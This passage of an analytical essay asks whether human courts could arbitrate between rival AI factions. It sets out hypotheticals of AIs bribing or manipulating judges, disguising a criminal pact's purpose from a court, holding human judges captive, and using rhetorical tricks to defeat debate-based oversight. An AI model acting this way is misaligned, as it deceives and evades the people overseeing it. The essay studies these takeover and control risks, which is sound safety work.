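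The rivals could get most of the benefit of both machine and human judges by letting a machine decide first and allowing the loser to appeal to a person. If they had 10,000 disputes a year and appealed 1% of them, people would hear 100 cases. The machine would have to rule much as human judges would, or every loser would appeal. The appealed cases would probably be the most valuable and the hardest to understand.

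## Would human arbiters be neutral, competent and hard to corrupt?

In a dispute between rival AIs over something valuable, the party in the wrong would have a lot to gain from misleading or bribing a human judge, and governments would have a reason to interfere.

### Bias against AIs and bias between them

An AI that sues a person has reason to doubt the judge's neutrality, because the judge is also human. *Proposal for making credible commitments to AIs* offers a way around this problem for developers who want to pay a possibly disloyal AI for a few years of safe, useful work. The author suspects that even if AIs had the right to sue, they might not trust human courts to enforce their claims against humans "when push comes to shove".

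The plan therefore keeps AIs out of court. The developer signs contracts with several people whom the AI trusts. Each publicly recommends that AIs work for the developer, and the developer pays them if the AI keeps its side of the deal. They also promise to spend the money as the AI wishes. No court could enforce that promise, but the AI only has to trust courts to enforce a person's contract with a company, which courts do routinely.

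One commenter doubted that a human representative would make much difference, because an AI would still be suspicious of a legal system that humans had made for themselves. The commenter compared the AI's position to that of a Palestinian in an Israeli court, or an Israeli in a Palestinian one.

A judge's bias toward humans would favor neither side in a dispute between two AIs unless people had a stake in one of them. For example, if system A's datacentre employs half of the judge's home town and system B has no human allies, a ruling for A also benefits the judge's neighbors. The rivals could adapt the proposal by each suing through human representatives, so the judge would see an ordinary dispute between people. That would also get around the AIs' lack of standing, but each side could then try to bribe or persuade the other's representatives as well as the judge.

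### Governments with an interest in the outcome

A fair judge may still answer to a government that isn't neutral and might support the AI its own companies built. Rivals from two countries could go to a third, as Iran and the United States went to Algeria, but many countries depend on a larger one for trade or protection.

A government might also want to weaken both AIs, in which case its courts would favor neither but would still be useless to them. Suppose that under government pressure, the arbiter in the exchange between A and B penalizes 95% of defaulters and half of all honest parties. The bond would have to exceed 13.3 to deter default. Wrongful penalties would then cost an honest party 6.7 on average, more than the 4 it gains from the trade. A and B would both refuse the trade, even though the arbiter treats them alike.

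The government could also take the deposits. In 2022, Western governments froze about $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves. Most of it was at Euroclear, a Belgian company that holds securities for clients around the world. Euroclear had no quarrel with Russia, but it had to obey the law where it operated. Governments might find it easier to justify freezing the assets of AIs that nobody controls.

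Choosing arbiters from several countries helps if their governments act independently. Suppose arbiters in three countries control a deposit, any two of them can move it, and each government has a 10% chance of taking over its own arbiter. The chance that governments take over at least two is only 2.8%. But the governments that froze Russia's reserves acted together, and governments frightened of AI might do the same, so rivals would do best to choose countries on bad terms with each other.

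### Bargains that a court would refuse

Courts do not enforce agreements to commit crimes, even when one party has cheated the other. In 1725, a highwayman called John Everet sued his partner, Joseph Williams, in the English Court of Exchequer for a bigger share of their profits. His claim described their robberies as ordinary business dealings. The court dismissed it and fined his solicitors.

A human court therefore could not enforce a pact between AIs to act against people. Suppose A and B agree to break into a bank's computers and share the money, but B keeps it all. If A sues, B can defeat the claim by revealing what the agreement was for. B would also incriminate itself, but when deciding whether to trust B, A could hardly rely on that risk to keep B quiet.

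The two AIs might try to hide the purpose of their contract. It could require B to pay A if a certain account held a certain sum on 1 June, which would happen only if the theft succeeded. A judge who knew nothing about the theft might enforce it. This is a subtler version of what Everet tried, and it would fail if anyone told the judge what the contract was for. A private arbitrator might be less scrupulous than a court, but would risk prison and could blackmail both sides. AIs that wanted such a pact would need another mechanism, such as a merger or a jointly built enforcer like Consensus-1 in AI 2027.

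The limit covers only illegal acts, and the law doesn't forbid everything that harms people. If A and B agreed to divide up a region's farmland for datacentres and no law prohibited it, a court would enforce the agreement.

### Speed and evidence

Human courts are slow by an AI's standards, but the delay matters less for a bond than for an order to pay. B hands over its deposit before the trade starts, so if it defaults and loses the case, it gains nothing by delaying the hearing. The delay is worse for honest parties, because if A falsely accuses B, B has to wait to get its deposit back.

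Some human procedures are fairly quick. In British construction disputes, an adjudicator normally has 28 days to decide, and the parties must comply at once, even if they plan to reopen the question in court. But in 28 days, an AI that thinks at 50 times human speed could do as much thinking as a human does in almost four years, which is another reason to let a machine rule first.

Evidence is a harder problem because the judge may need AI expert witnesses to explain it. If each side brings its own AI expert, the judge has to choose which one to believe. If the court appoints one, the rivals have to agree on who trained it, as they would for an AI judge.

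Some AI testimony is easy to check even when only an AI could have produced it. If A's expert says that B's chip design is faulty, the expert can name a calculation that the chip gets wrong. A technician can then run it in court, and the judge doesn't need to know how the expert found it. But no such test can show whether A withheld its newer chips out of greed or caution.

### When the judge's assistant comes from one side

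AI can influence a case even when it supplies no evidence, because some judges have started to use it in their work. LawNext's *Survey Finds Majority of Federal Judges Have Used AI in Their Work* (2026) describes a December 2025 survey of 502 randomly chosen US federal judges. Of the 112 who replied, 61.6% had used AI in their work, but only 22.4% used it daily or weekly. Legal research was the most common use, at 30%. Only 1.8% used AI to draft orders or opinions, and the same share used it to make decisions.

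These figures are rough, since most of the judges didn't reply, those who did may have understated their use, and some didn't know what their staff were doing. In 2025, a federal judge in New Jersey blamed an intern's use of AI for a flawed opinion and banned the technology from his chambers, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges' AI Blunders Spark Debate on Technology Use in Courts* (2025). Others have chosen to use AI. Bloomberg Law's *Courts Explore More AI Use as Lawyers Take the Lead, Judges Say* (2026) reports that a magistrate judge in Florida used an AI tool during a hearing to research a question that had just come up.

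The judges in the survey most often used an AI tool from the legal publisher Westlaw, followed by ChatGPT. Kolt expects a handful of base models to underlie most legal AI agents and pass on their reasoning and values. He calls the result a "legal monoculture".

Suppose that A and the judge's research tool share a base model. Even if the judge writes every word of the ruling, the tool chooses which of 500 documents to list first and what to leave out of its summaries. It could favor A without being secretly loyal to A. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) mentions earlier research in which AI judges tended to prefer their own output. If A and the tool find the same arguments convincing, A can appeal to the tool just by writing what A finds convincing.

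The rivals could insist that the judge use no AI, but they would have trouble checking this, and a judge without AI might be unable to cope with the evidence. A more practical rule would have the judge put each question to two assistants, one related to each side, and read the original documents wherever the answers differ. Each party could also name a few documents that the judge must read in full, which would protect B if an assistant left out B's best evidence.

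### How persuasive AIs are

A judge who uses no AI still has to read what the parties' AIs write. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments comparing AI systems with human persuaders, with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations.

In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text, and rated it again. Nobody told them whether their partner was a human or an AI. The table shows how much each group of humans changed opinions relative to a chat about an unrelated topic, and how much more the AI systems changed them.

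| Human persuaders | Change in opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top tenth of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching with the AI | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to charity. AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, and professional canvassers raised it by 7 pence.

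The AI's advantage seems to have come from volume. It usually replied in under a second with about 294 words, while the debaters took 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37 and did no better than the coached debaters. False claims also seemed to persuade participants about as well as true ones, and whether participants felt their partner had lied was almost unrelated to the share of claims that were false.

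Judges might do better than the study's participants, who were online volunteers giving opinions on policy, usually after about 14 minutes with one persuader and nobody to contradict it. Hackenburg and colleagues did not test courtrooms, and they note that face-to-face settings might change the result. The effect also faded, falling from 12.9 points to 1.9 among participants who answered again five to ten months later. A ruling takes effect immediately, but a judge who heard an appeal months later might be less affected by the original persuasion.

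The experiments are most relevant to disputes between an AI and a human. When two AIs argue, both may be highly persuasive, and the question is whether the honest one has an advantage.

### Rules that make a judge harder to sway

Courts already limit how much the parties can write. US federal appeals courts, for example, normally allow 13,000 words for a main brief. The results of Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that such limits would help against an AI that wins by making a large number of claims. The limits wouldn't make it harmless, since their slowed-down AI still matched some of the world's best debaters.

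Written procedure also lets each side see everything the other tells the judge, so neither can send the judge a private message. It makes it harder for either side to adjust its story to the judge's reactions. The rivals could also submit their arguments at the same time, so that neither gains by writing last.

A panel of judges protects better against bribery than against persuasion. Suppose each judge whom one of the AI systems tries to bribe has a 30% chance of reporting it. The system then has a 70% chance of bribing a single judge undetected, but only a 24% chance of bribing the four it needs on a panel of seven. But sending a misleading argument to seven judges takes no more effort than sending it to one, and it may fool them all in the same way.

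### Letting each rival expose the other

Unlike Hackenburg's participants, a judge would have an opposing party to point out when an AI is wrong. Since 2018, researchers have studied a similar setup as a way for people to supervise AIs that know more than they do. Two AIs argue for opposite answers, and a person or a weaker AI decides which is right. The researchers hope that a lie is harder to defend than to expose.

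In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025), 68 people judged whether claims about COVID-19 were true. Half of them distrusted mainstream views on the disease. Their accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after they questioned two AIs on opposite sides. A single AI that argued for a randomly chosen side didn't help. When it argued for the wrong answer to people who had started with the right one, only 49% of their final answers were still right. A judge who heard only one party might be just as easy to mislead.

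*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used less familiar scientific and technical topics and arranged for about half of the participants to start with a false belief. After reading a short debate, participants were right 57.6% of the time, up from 41.3%. Combining several people's separate votes, weighted by confidence, raised this to 65.3%. Letting group members discuss the case added nothing, so a panel might do better to vote without conferring.

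These scores are low for a court. Even an arbiter who was right 70% of the time was too unreliable for the exchange between A and B. The participants weren't trained judges, and they read only three short speeches from each side. But the questions were about known facts, while rival AIs might argue about events that no human has seen.

A poor judge could still be useful if honest deals rarely reached court. Suppose the judge is right 57.6% of the time and the winner of a complaint collects the bond. If A has to stake between 74% and 136% of the bond to complain, A profits on average only from true complaints. A bond just above 10.4 would then keep B honest.

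Manipulation could remove such a judge's narrow margin over chance. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) had 369 people read AI debates about detective stories and choose between the culprit and an innocent suspect. In most of the debates, one side used a rhetorical trick, such as needless length, jargon, a logical fallacy or a first impression that was hard to overcome. On average, the tricks moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points toward the side that used them. If a dishonest party could do the same to Carro's participants, the participants would be right only 49% of the time, and no bond would work. The two experiments are too different for this to be a forecast, but it shows that a small amount of manipulation might be enough to remove the margin.

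The detective study may overstate the danger. Liu and colleagues kept only tricks that had already swayed at least one AI judge. They also left the other side's speeches unchanged, so the opponent never pointed out the trick, which a real rival would have done. The 30% of participants who could say which side had used a trick chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the others. Exposing a trick might therefore weaken it, although careful readers may be better at both spotting tricks and solving mysteries.

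The order of the speeches may matter even more. Participants were right 63% of the time when the honest side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. The experiment used only four stories, each with a fixed order, so differences between the stories could explain some of the gap. A panel could guard against order effects by having half its members read A's case first and the other half B's.

Participants who cited physical evidence for their choice were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for those who gave other reasons. Liu and colleagues suggest that checklists could help judges examine the evidence and logic before they decide. In a dispute over chips, judges might use a checklist to record which measurement each claim depends on and whether anyone has repeated it.

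Elasky and colleagues found something similar with AI judges, which had to decide whether a stronger model's answers to programming and logic problems were correct. Adding a critic helped in three of the five pairs of models they tested. In those pairs, the critic was better than the judge at recognizing wrong answers, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarizing them. Further rounds of argument made no measurable difference. A human court might also learn more from one objection it can test than from a long exchange between experts.

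Debate doesn't give human judges a clear advantage over machines. On Carro's questions, five leading AI models that the researchers had not given false beliefs were right 79% to 96% of the time after the debate. They had done about as well before it, probably because they already knew many of the answers. That knowledge would help less in a dispute about what happened last month in A's datacentre.

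Rahman et al. and Carro et al. had the same model argue both sides of each debate. Real rivals would differ in skill, so an honest AI could lose to a better debater. The honest AI could hire a stronger AI to argue for it, if one existed that had no ties to its opponent.

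## How long the role would last and what it would buy for people

Human judges would be slow and sometimes wrong, so rival AIs would use them only while the alternatives were worse. Better alternatives would emerge much earlier for some kinds of deal than for others. Even while humans still judged disputes between powerful AIs, doing so would not by itself make people safe from those AIs.

### Small deals leave first

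A simple comparison with made-up numbers shows the pattern. Two AI systems make a deal worth V and can protect it in one of two ways. A human arbiter costs 50 in fees and delay and has a 1% risk of corruption. A machine device costs 1 and has a risk r of a hidden flaw that one side can exploit. In both cases, failure loses the whole V. The arbiter therefore costs 50 + 0.01V on average and the machine costs 1 + rV, so the machine is cheaper when

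r < 0.01 + 49/V.

The machine is the better choice when r is below about 50% for a deal worth 100, 5.9% for one worth 1,000, and 1% for one worth 1,000,000. The fixed cost of 50 is so large relative to a small deal that rivals would accept a very unreliable machine to avoid it. It hardly matters on a huge deal, so the rivals just compare the two risks.

As AI developers improve their devices, r should fall over time. If r were 10%, only deals worth less than about 540 would have left human courts. At 2%, the limit would be 4,900, and at 1.1% it would be 49,000. Below 1%, every deal would leave. The largest deals would therefore leave last, and at nearly the same time.

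A system that needs extra computing time tonight gains little from a ruling next month, so urgent deals would leave human courts early even if they were large. Deals with open-ended terms such as "comparable capacity" would stay longer, because a machine is more likely to get those terms wrong.

### Large stakes tempt the arbiter most

The comparison assumes that the risk of corruption is 1% whatever the deal is worth. But bribing a judge with 50,000 would make no sense in a dispute over 1,000 and would be cheap in a dispute over a million. Suppose instead that the risk is 1% for a deal worth 1,000 and doubles each time the value grows tenfold.

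| Value of the deal | Machine wins below this risk, if corruption stays at 1% | Machine wins below this risk, if corruption rises with value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 50% | 49.5% |
| 1,000 | 5.9% | 5.9% |
| 10,000 | 1.5% | 2.5% |
| 100,000 | 1.05% | 4.05% |
| 1,000,000 | 1.005% | 8% |

Rival AI systems would now use a device with a 4% risk of a flaw for their smallest and largest deals, leaving human courts with some of the mid-sized ones.

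Large stakes give rivals more reason to search for flaws in the machine, so r would probably rise with value too. The largest deals stay with people only if human arbiters are harder to corrupt than machines are to subvert. People have one advantage here, because a bribe corrupts only one judge, while a flaw may work against every deal that relies on the same device.

Some machine devices also become more expensive as the stakes grow. Budish (2024), in *Trust at Scale*, studied public blockchains, where anyone who controls most of the resources that maintain the record can rewrite it. To deter an attack, the network has to keep paying honest participants enough that outdoing them would cost more than an attacker could gain, so the payments must grow in proportion to that gain. Bitcoin has paid them about $36 million a day in recent years.

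Budish compares this to protecting a bank with guards alone. An ordinary bank needs fewer guards because police and prisons also deter robbers, and the same police can protect many banks. If securing a blockchain added 2% of V to the machine's cost, every deal above 4,900 would stay with the human arbiter, even if the device had no flaws.

That advantage may not hold for AI factions, since human police might not deter them. Other devices, such as a program on chips that both sides have checked, would also avoid the cost of a public network. A blockchain becomes much cheaper to secure if an attacker loses its equipment or deposit, but somebody or something has to impose that loss.

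A court that spreads its fixed costs over many deals would also have to charge more per deal when customers leave. Suppose 40 of the arbiter's fee of 50 goes toward those fixed costs. If nine in ten deals leave, the 40 rises to 400 and the fee to 410. For a deal worth 10,000, the machine is then the better choice at any risk below 5.1%, up from 1.5%. Losing small deals could therefore drive away larger ones even if the machines didn't improve.

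### What could keep people in the role

A machine that costs less than a human arbiter might still go unused for years. For a deal worth 1,000, a machine with a 3% risk costs 31 on average and a human arbiter costs 60. If the two sides together had to spend 1,000 on checking the machine, they would need 35 deals to recover the money. Rivals that trade only occasionally would have little reason to do so. If there were several factions, each would also prefer to let others try the machine and discover its flaws.

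Precedent and habit work in the same direction, since each side expects the other to return to the court they used last time. But habit may matter less to AIs than to people. The University of Oxford's *The Rule of Law after the Anthropocene* (2024), a lecture abstract, argues that law is valuable because people can process only so much information, are prone to bias and find it hard to coordinate. Agents without these limits have less reason to value it. They would still have a commitment problem, however, because system A will refuse to deliver first if it understands that system B would gain by not delivering in return.

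Human control of banks and registries might last longer. Ownership of land, company shares and bank deposits consists largely of entries in records that people keep, so a machine could order a transfer but couldn't make it legally effective by itself. Salib and Goldstein expect lawyers, judges, police and even soldiers to enforce existing law by default. Changing the law takes coordination, which is slow and difficult. But this control helps only while legal title is worth more than physical possession, and a faction that guards a datacentre with its own machines doesn't need a deed to it.

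The human role could also fade without anybody deciding to end it. A court could keep its name and its judges while AIs took over more and more of the judges' work. Kolt thinks such a shift would challenge the idea that legal institutions get their legitimacy from their human origins.

The role could end much faster than that. If one faction defeated the others, or if they merged, there would be no disputes left to judge. A device that both sides could verify might end the role nearly as suddenly. In the comparison with a constant 1% risk of corruption, cutting r from 1.1% to 0.9% would take away every deal worth more than 49,000.

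### When everyone can see the end coming

A foreseeable end to trade can start a conflict early. In the war game that Salib and Goldstein use, a side that attacks a peaceful opponent gets 5,000, and each side gets 1,000 if both attack. Suppose both sides know that trade will stop tomorrow and that they will then fight. A side that trades today gets 3 from the trade and 1,000 from the war. If it attacks today while the other is still trading, it gets 5,000. Attacking today is also better if the other side attacks today. The same reasoning applies to each earlier day, so the war starts as soon as both sides learn when trade will end.

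Salib accepted this objection when Filan raised a version of it, and said people should be "medium worried" about it. He added that a power in decline has an even stronger reason to fight early. The objection applies only if the end date is near and predictable, though, since an end 2 million years away wouldn't affect anyone's plans. If nobody can predict when people will lose their property to AIs, as the supplement to If Anyone Builds It suggests, the uncertainty might help keep the peace for a while.

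How long the role lasts also depends on what the factions trade. Salib and Goldstein note that exchanging existing resources creates value only until each resource has gone to whoever can use it best. Two factions that only swapped datacentres for power stations would soon run out of worthwhile trades, while factions that kept inventing new chips would have something to trade for much longer.

If a machine replaces human courts as the arbiter, rival AI factions can keep trading and would still lose future business by fighting. The change would be worse for people, because an AI that left them alone only because it needed their courts would no longer have that reason.

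Some deals could still work shortly before a known end date. Suppose a human court will stop operating on day 100, a delivery takes 40 days and a hearing takes 30. A and B can start as late as day 30, because the court will have paid out the bond by day 100 whatever happens. If the hearing took only 5 days, they could start as late as day 55.

Deals that depend on the hope of more trade are much more fragile. B has no reason to be honest in the last deal, so A refuses it. B then has nothing to lose by cheating in the deal before, and so on back to the first. A bond prevents this because B would lose the same 7.5 by cheating in the last deal as in the first. But it can't protect a promise that continues after the court has closed, such as a promise not to attack for five years.

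The arbiter also has to stay honest until the end. When the court is about to close, the prospect of future fees won't stop the arbiter from keeping the bond. Splitting control of the money would help, and so would choosing arbiters who expect to keep living among people who could punish them.

### How AI models behave near a known end

In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) tested 25 models in repeated games. Some games had a known length of ten rounds, so a purely selfish player reasoning backwards from the last round would defect from the beginning.

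A known end date stopped Gemini 3 Pro from cooperating in the tenth and last round, but it still cooperated 87% of the time in the first round and more than 54% of the time through the ninth. Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 started at 99% to 100% and still cooperated about 57% of the time in the last round. People in similar experiments usually end at 10% to 20%.

*Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) reports on a 15-round game in which the models didn't know when play would stop. Average cooperation stayed between 89% and 95% through the last round. The models could also message each other, so not knowing the end date may not be the only reason cooperation stayed high.

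More capable AIs might cheat earlier. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) found that none of the smaller models it tested worked backwards from the last round, although the more capable one responded to the length of the game. The models' failure to cheat early may therefore reflect a lack of skill rather than a willingness to cooperate. All these games were also played for points, while a faction that misjudged the last round of a real conflict might not survive it.

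### The captive court

Even if human arbitration lasted a long time, rival AIs would need only a few judges. If there were 100 appeals a year, a few dozen judges could probably hear them all. The other eight billion people would contribute nothing directly. The AIs could hold the judges captive, feed and guard them well, and take everything else.

Salib and Goldstein observe that parties to a contract can't credibly promise not to capture or destroy the institutions that enforce it. Two rivals might each stop the other from capturing the court alone, since neither would trust a court that its enemy controlled, but they could still capture it together.

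Captives might make poor judges. Their guards could threaten them in secret, and there would be no press or outside colleagues to expose a corrupt judge. Unlike the podestàs of Genoa, they would also have no careers to protect. Judges also depend on a society that trains lawyers and keeps revising its law, but that society needn't be large. Iceland runs a full court system with about 400,000 people, or 0.005% of the world's population. The need for good judges might therefore save a small country, but it doesn't explain why the AIs would spare anyone else.

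The rivals might not need living judges. *Against Coercion* (2026) mentions discussions of whether a superintelligence might replace human civilization with a digital copy, which could supply anything the superintelligence wanted from people with less risk and fewer resources. But rivals who distrusted each other would have to agree on who made and ran the copy, so they might prefer real people for a time.

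People could try to bargain collectively, refusing to serve as arbiters unless the AIs protected everyone. *Against Coercion* proposes a broad contract of this kind, in which AIs receive legal personhood and own the computing resources they need to exist. It argues that AIs would value the contract partly as protection against each other. But the refusal would be hard to sustain. If just one person in a million were willing to work for the AIs anyway, the AIs would have 8,000 recruits. They might reasonably wonder whether people who had abandoned everyone else could be neutral, but they might need only a few who were.

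### Helping the wrong parties cooperate

A fair court could also make people less safe. AIs that can't trade with each other must use resources to watch and deter their rivals, which may leave them weaker against people. A good arbiter would help them trade and so free some of those resources.

Suppose two AI factions each hold 45 units of resources and people hold 10. Trade under a human court creates another 45 units, and people collect 5% of this in fees. They then have 12.25 units out of 145, so they are richer, but their share has fallen from 10% to 8.4%. To keep their share, they would have to charge 10% of the gains. The higher fee would give the factions another reason to find a machine that could do the court's job.

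The court would refuse to enforce a pact against people, but the factions would still learn from their legal trades which promises the other side kept. They could later use that knowledge to make an agreement outside the courts.

How much people lose this way depends on how well the rivalry protected them. *A common sense argument for mutually misaligned AGIs* suggests that it would protect them very little. It argues that rival colonial powers combined against native peoples because they talked to each other so often that they had many more chances to improve on any offer the native peoples made. If AIs would combine against people in the same way even without a court, providing one does little extra harm.

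One reader of *A common sense argument for mutually misaligned AGIs* instead expects AIs that share some human goals to form a coalition around humanity, and thinks the others might form one against it. A court open to everyone would then help both groups. If the court served only AIs that obeyed the law in their dealings with humans, the others would have a reason to behave better, but also a reason to attack the court.

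### What people could gain in the meantime

Human arbitration would at least let people see some of what the factions were doing. The contracts would show who was buying chips, who owed what to whom, and which promises had failed. People would see less as small deals stopped going through human arbitration, since a thousand deals worth 1,000 each can move as much as one deal worth a million. A sudden loss of the largest cases would be a warning, because it might mean that the factions had found a device they trusted or were preparing to merge. People could use the warning only if they had already decided what to do, and it might come too late.

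Deposits would also give people some leverage. Salib pointed out to Filan that the main way to punish an AI without property is to shut it down or retrain it. An AI with money can face a small fine for a small offense, so it doesn't have to treat every penalty as a threat to its existence.

He also suggested using the period of cooperation to shape what came after it. For example, people could grant an AI property rights only if it accepted rules that slowed AI progress without stopping it. The AI might agree if it preferred a safer, smaller gain to a gamble on winning everything. Rival factions would each want proof that the other was slowing down too, and human inspectors might be able to provide some of it. The extra time would be most useful if people used it to learn how to check what AI systems want, because that would help them even after those systems stopped using the courts.

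A war between AI factions could kill a great many bystanders. Salib told Filan that wars tend to begin when the two sides disagree about who would win, rather than when both are equally unsure. Suppose two factions dispute something worth 100, and each would lose 30 by fighting, whoever won. If each believes it has an 85% chance of winning, each expects 85 − 30 = 55 from fighting, and no division of the 100 can give both that much.

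Now suppose that both factions let an arbiter examine their forces and accept its estimate that the odds are even. Each then expects only 20 from a war, so both would do better with any division that gives each of them more than 20. If the arbiter finds that one side really does have an 85% chance, the factions can still avoid a war, but the weaker one has to accept less than half. Either settlement would usually be safer for people nearby than a war, unless the factions were dividing up something that belonged to those people.
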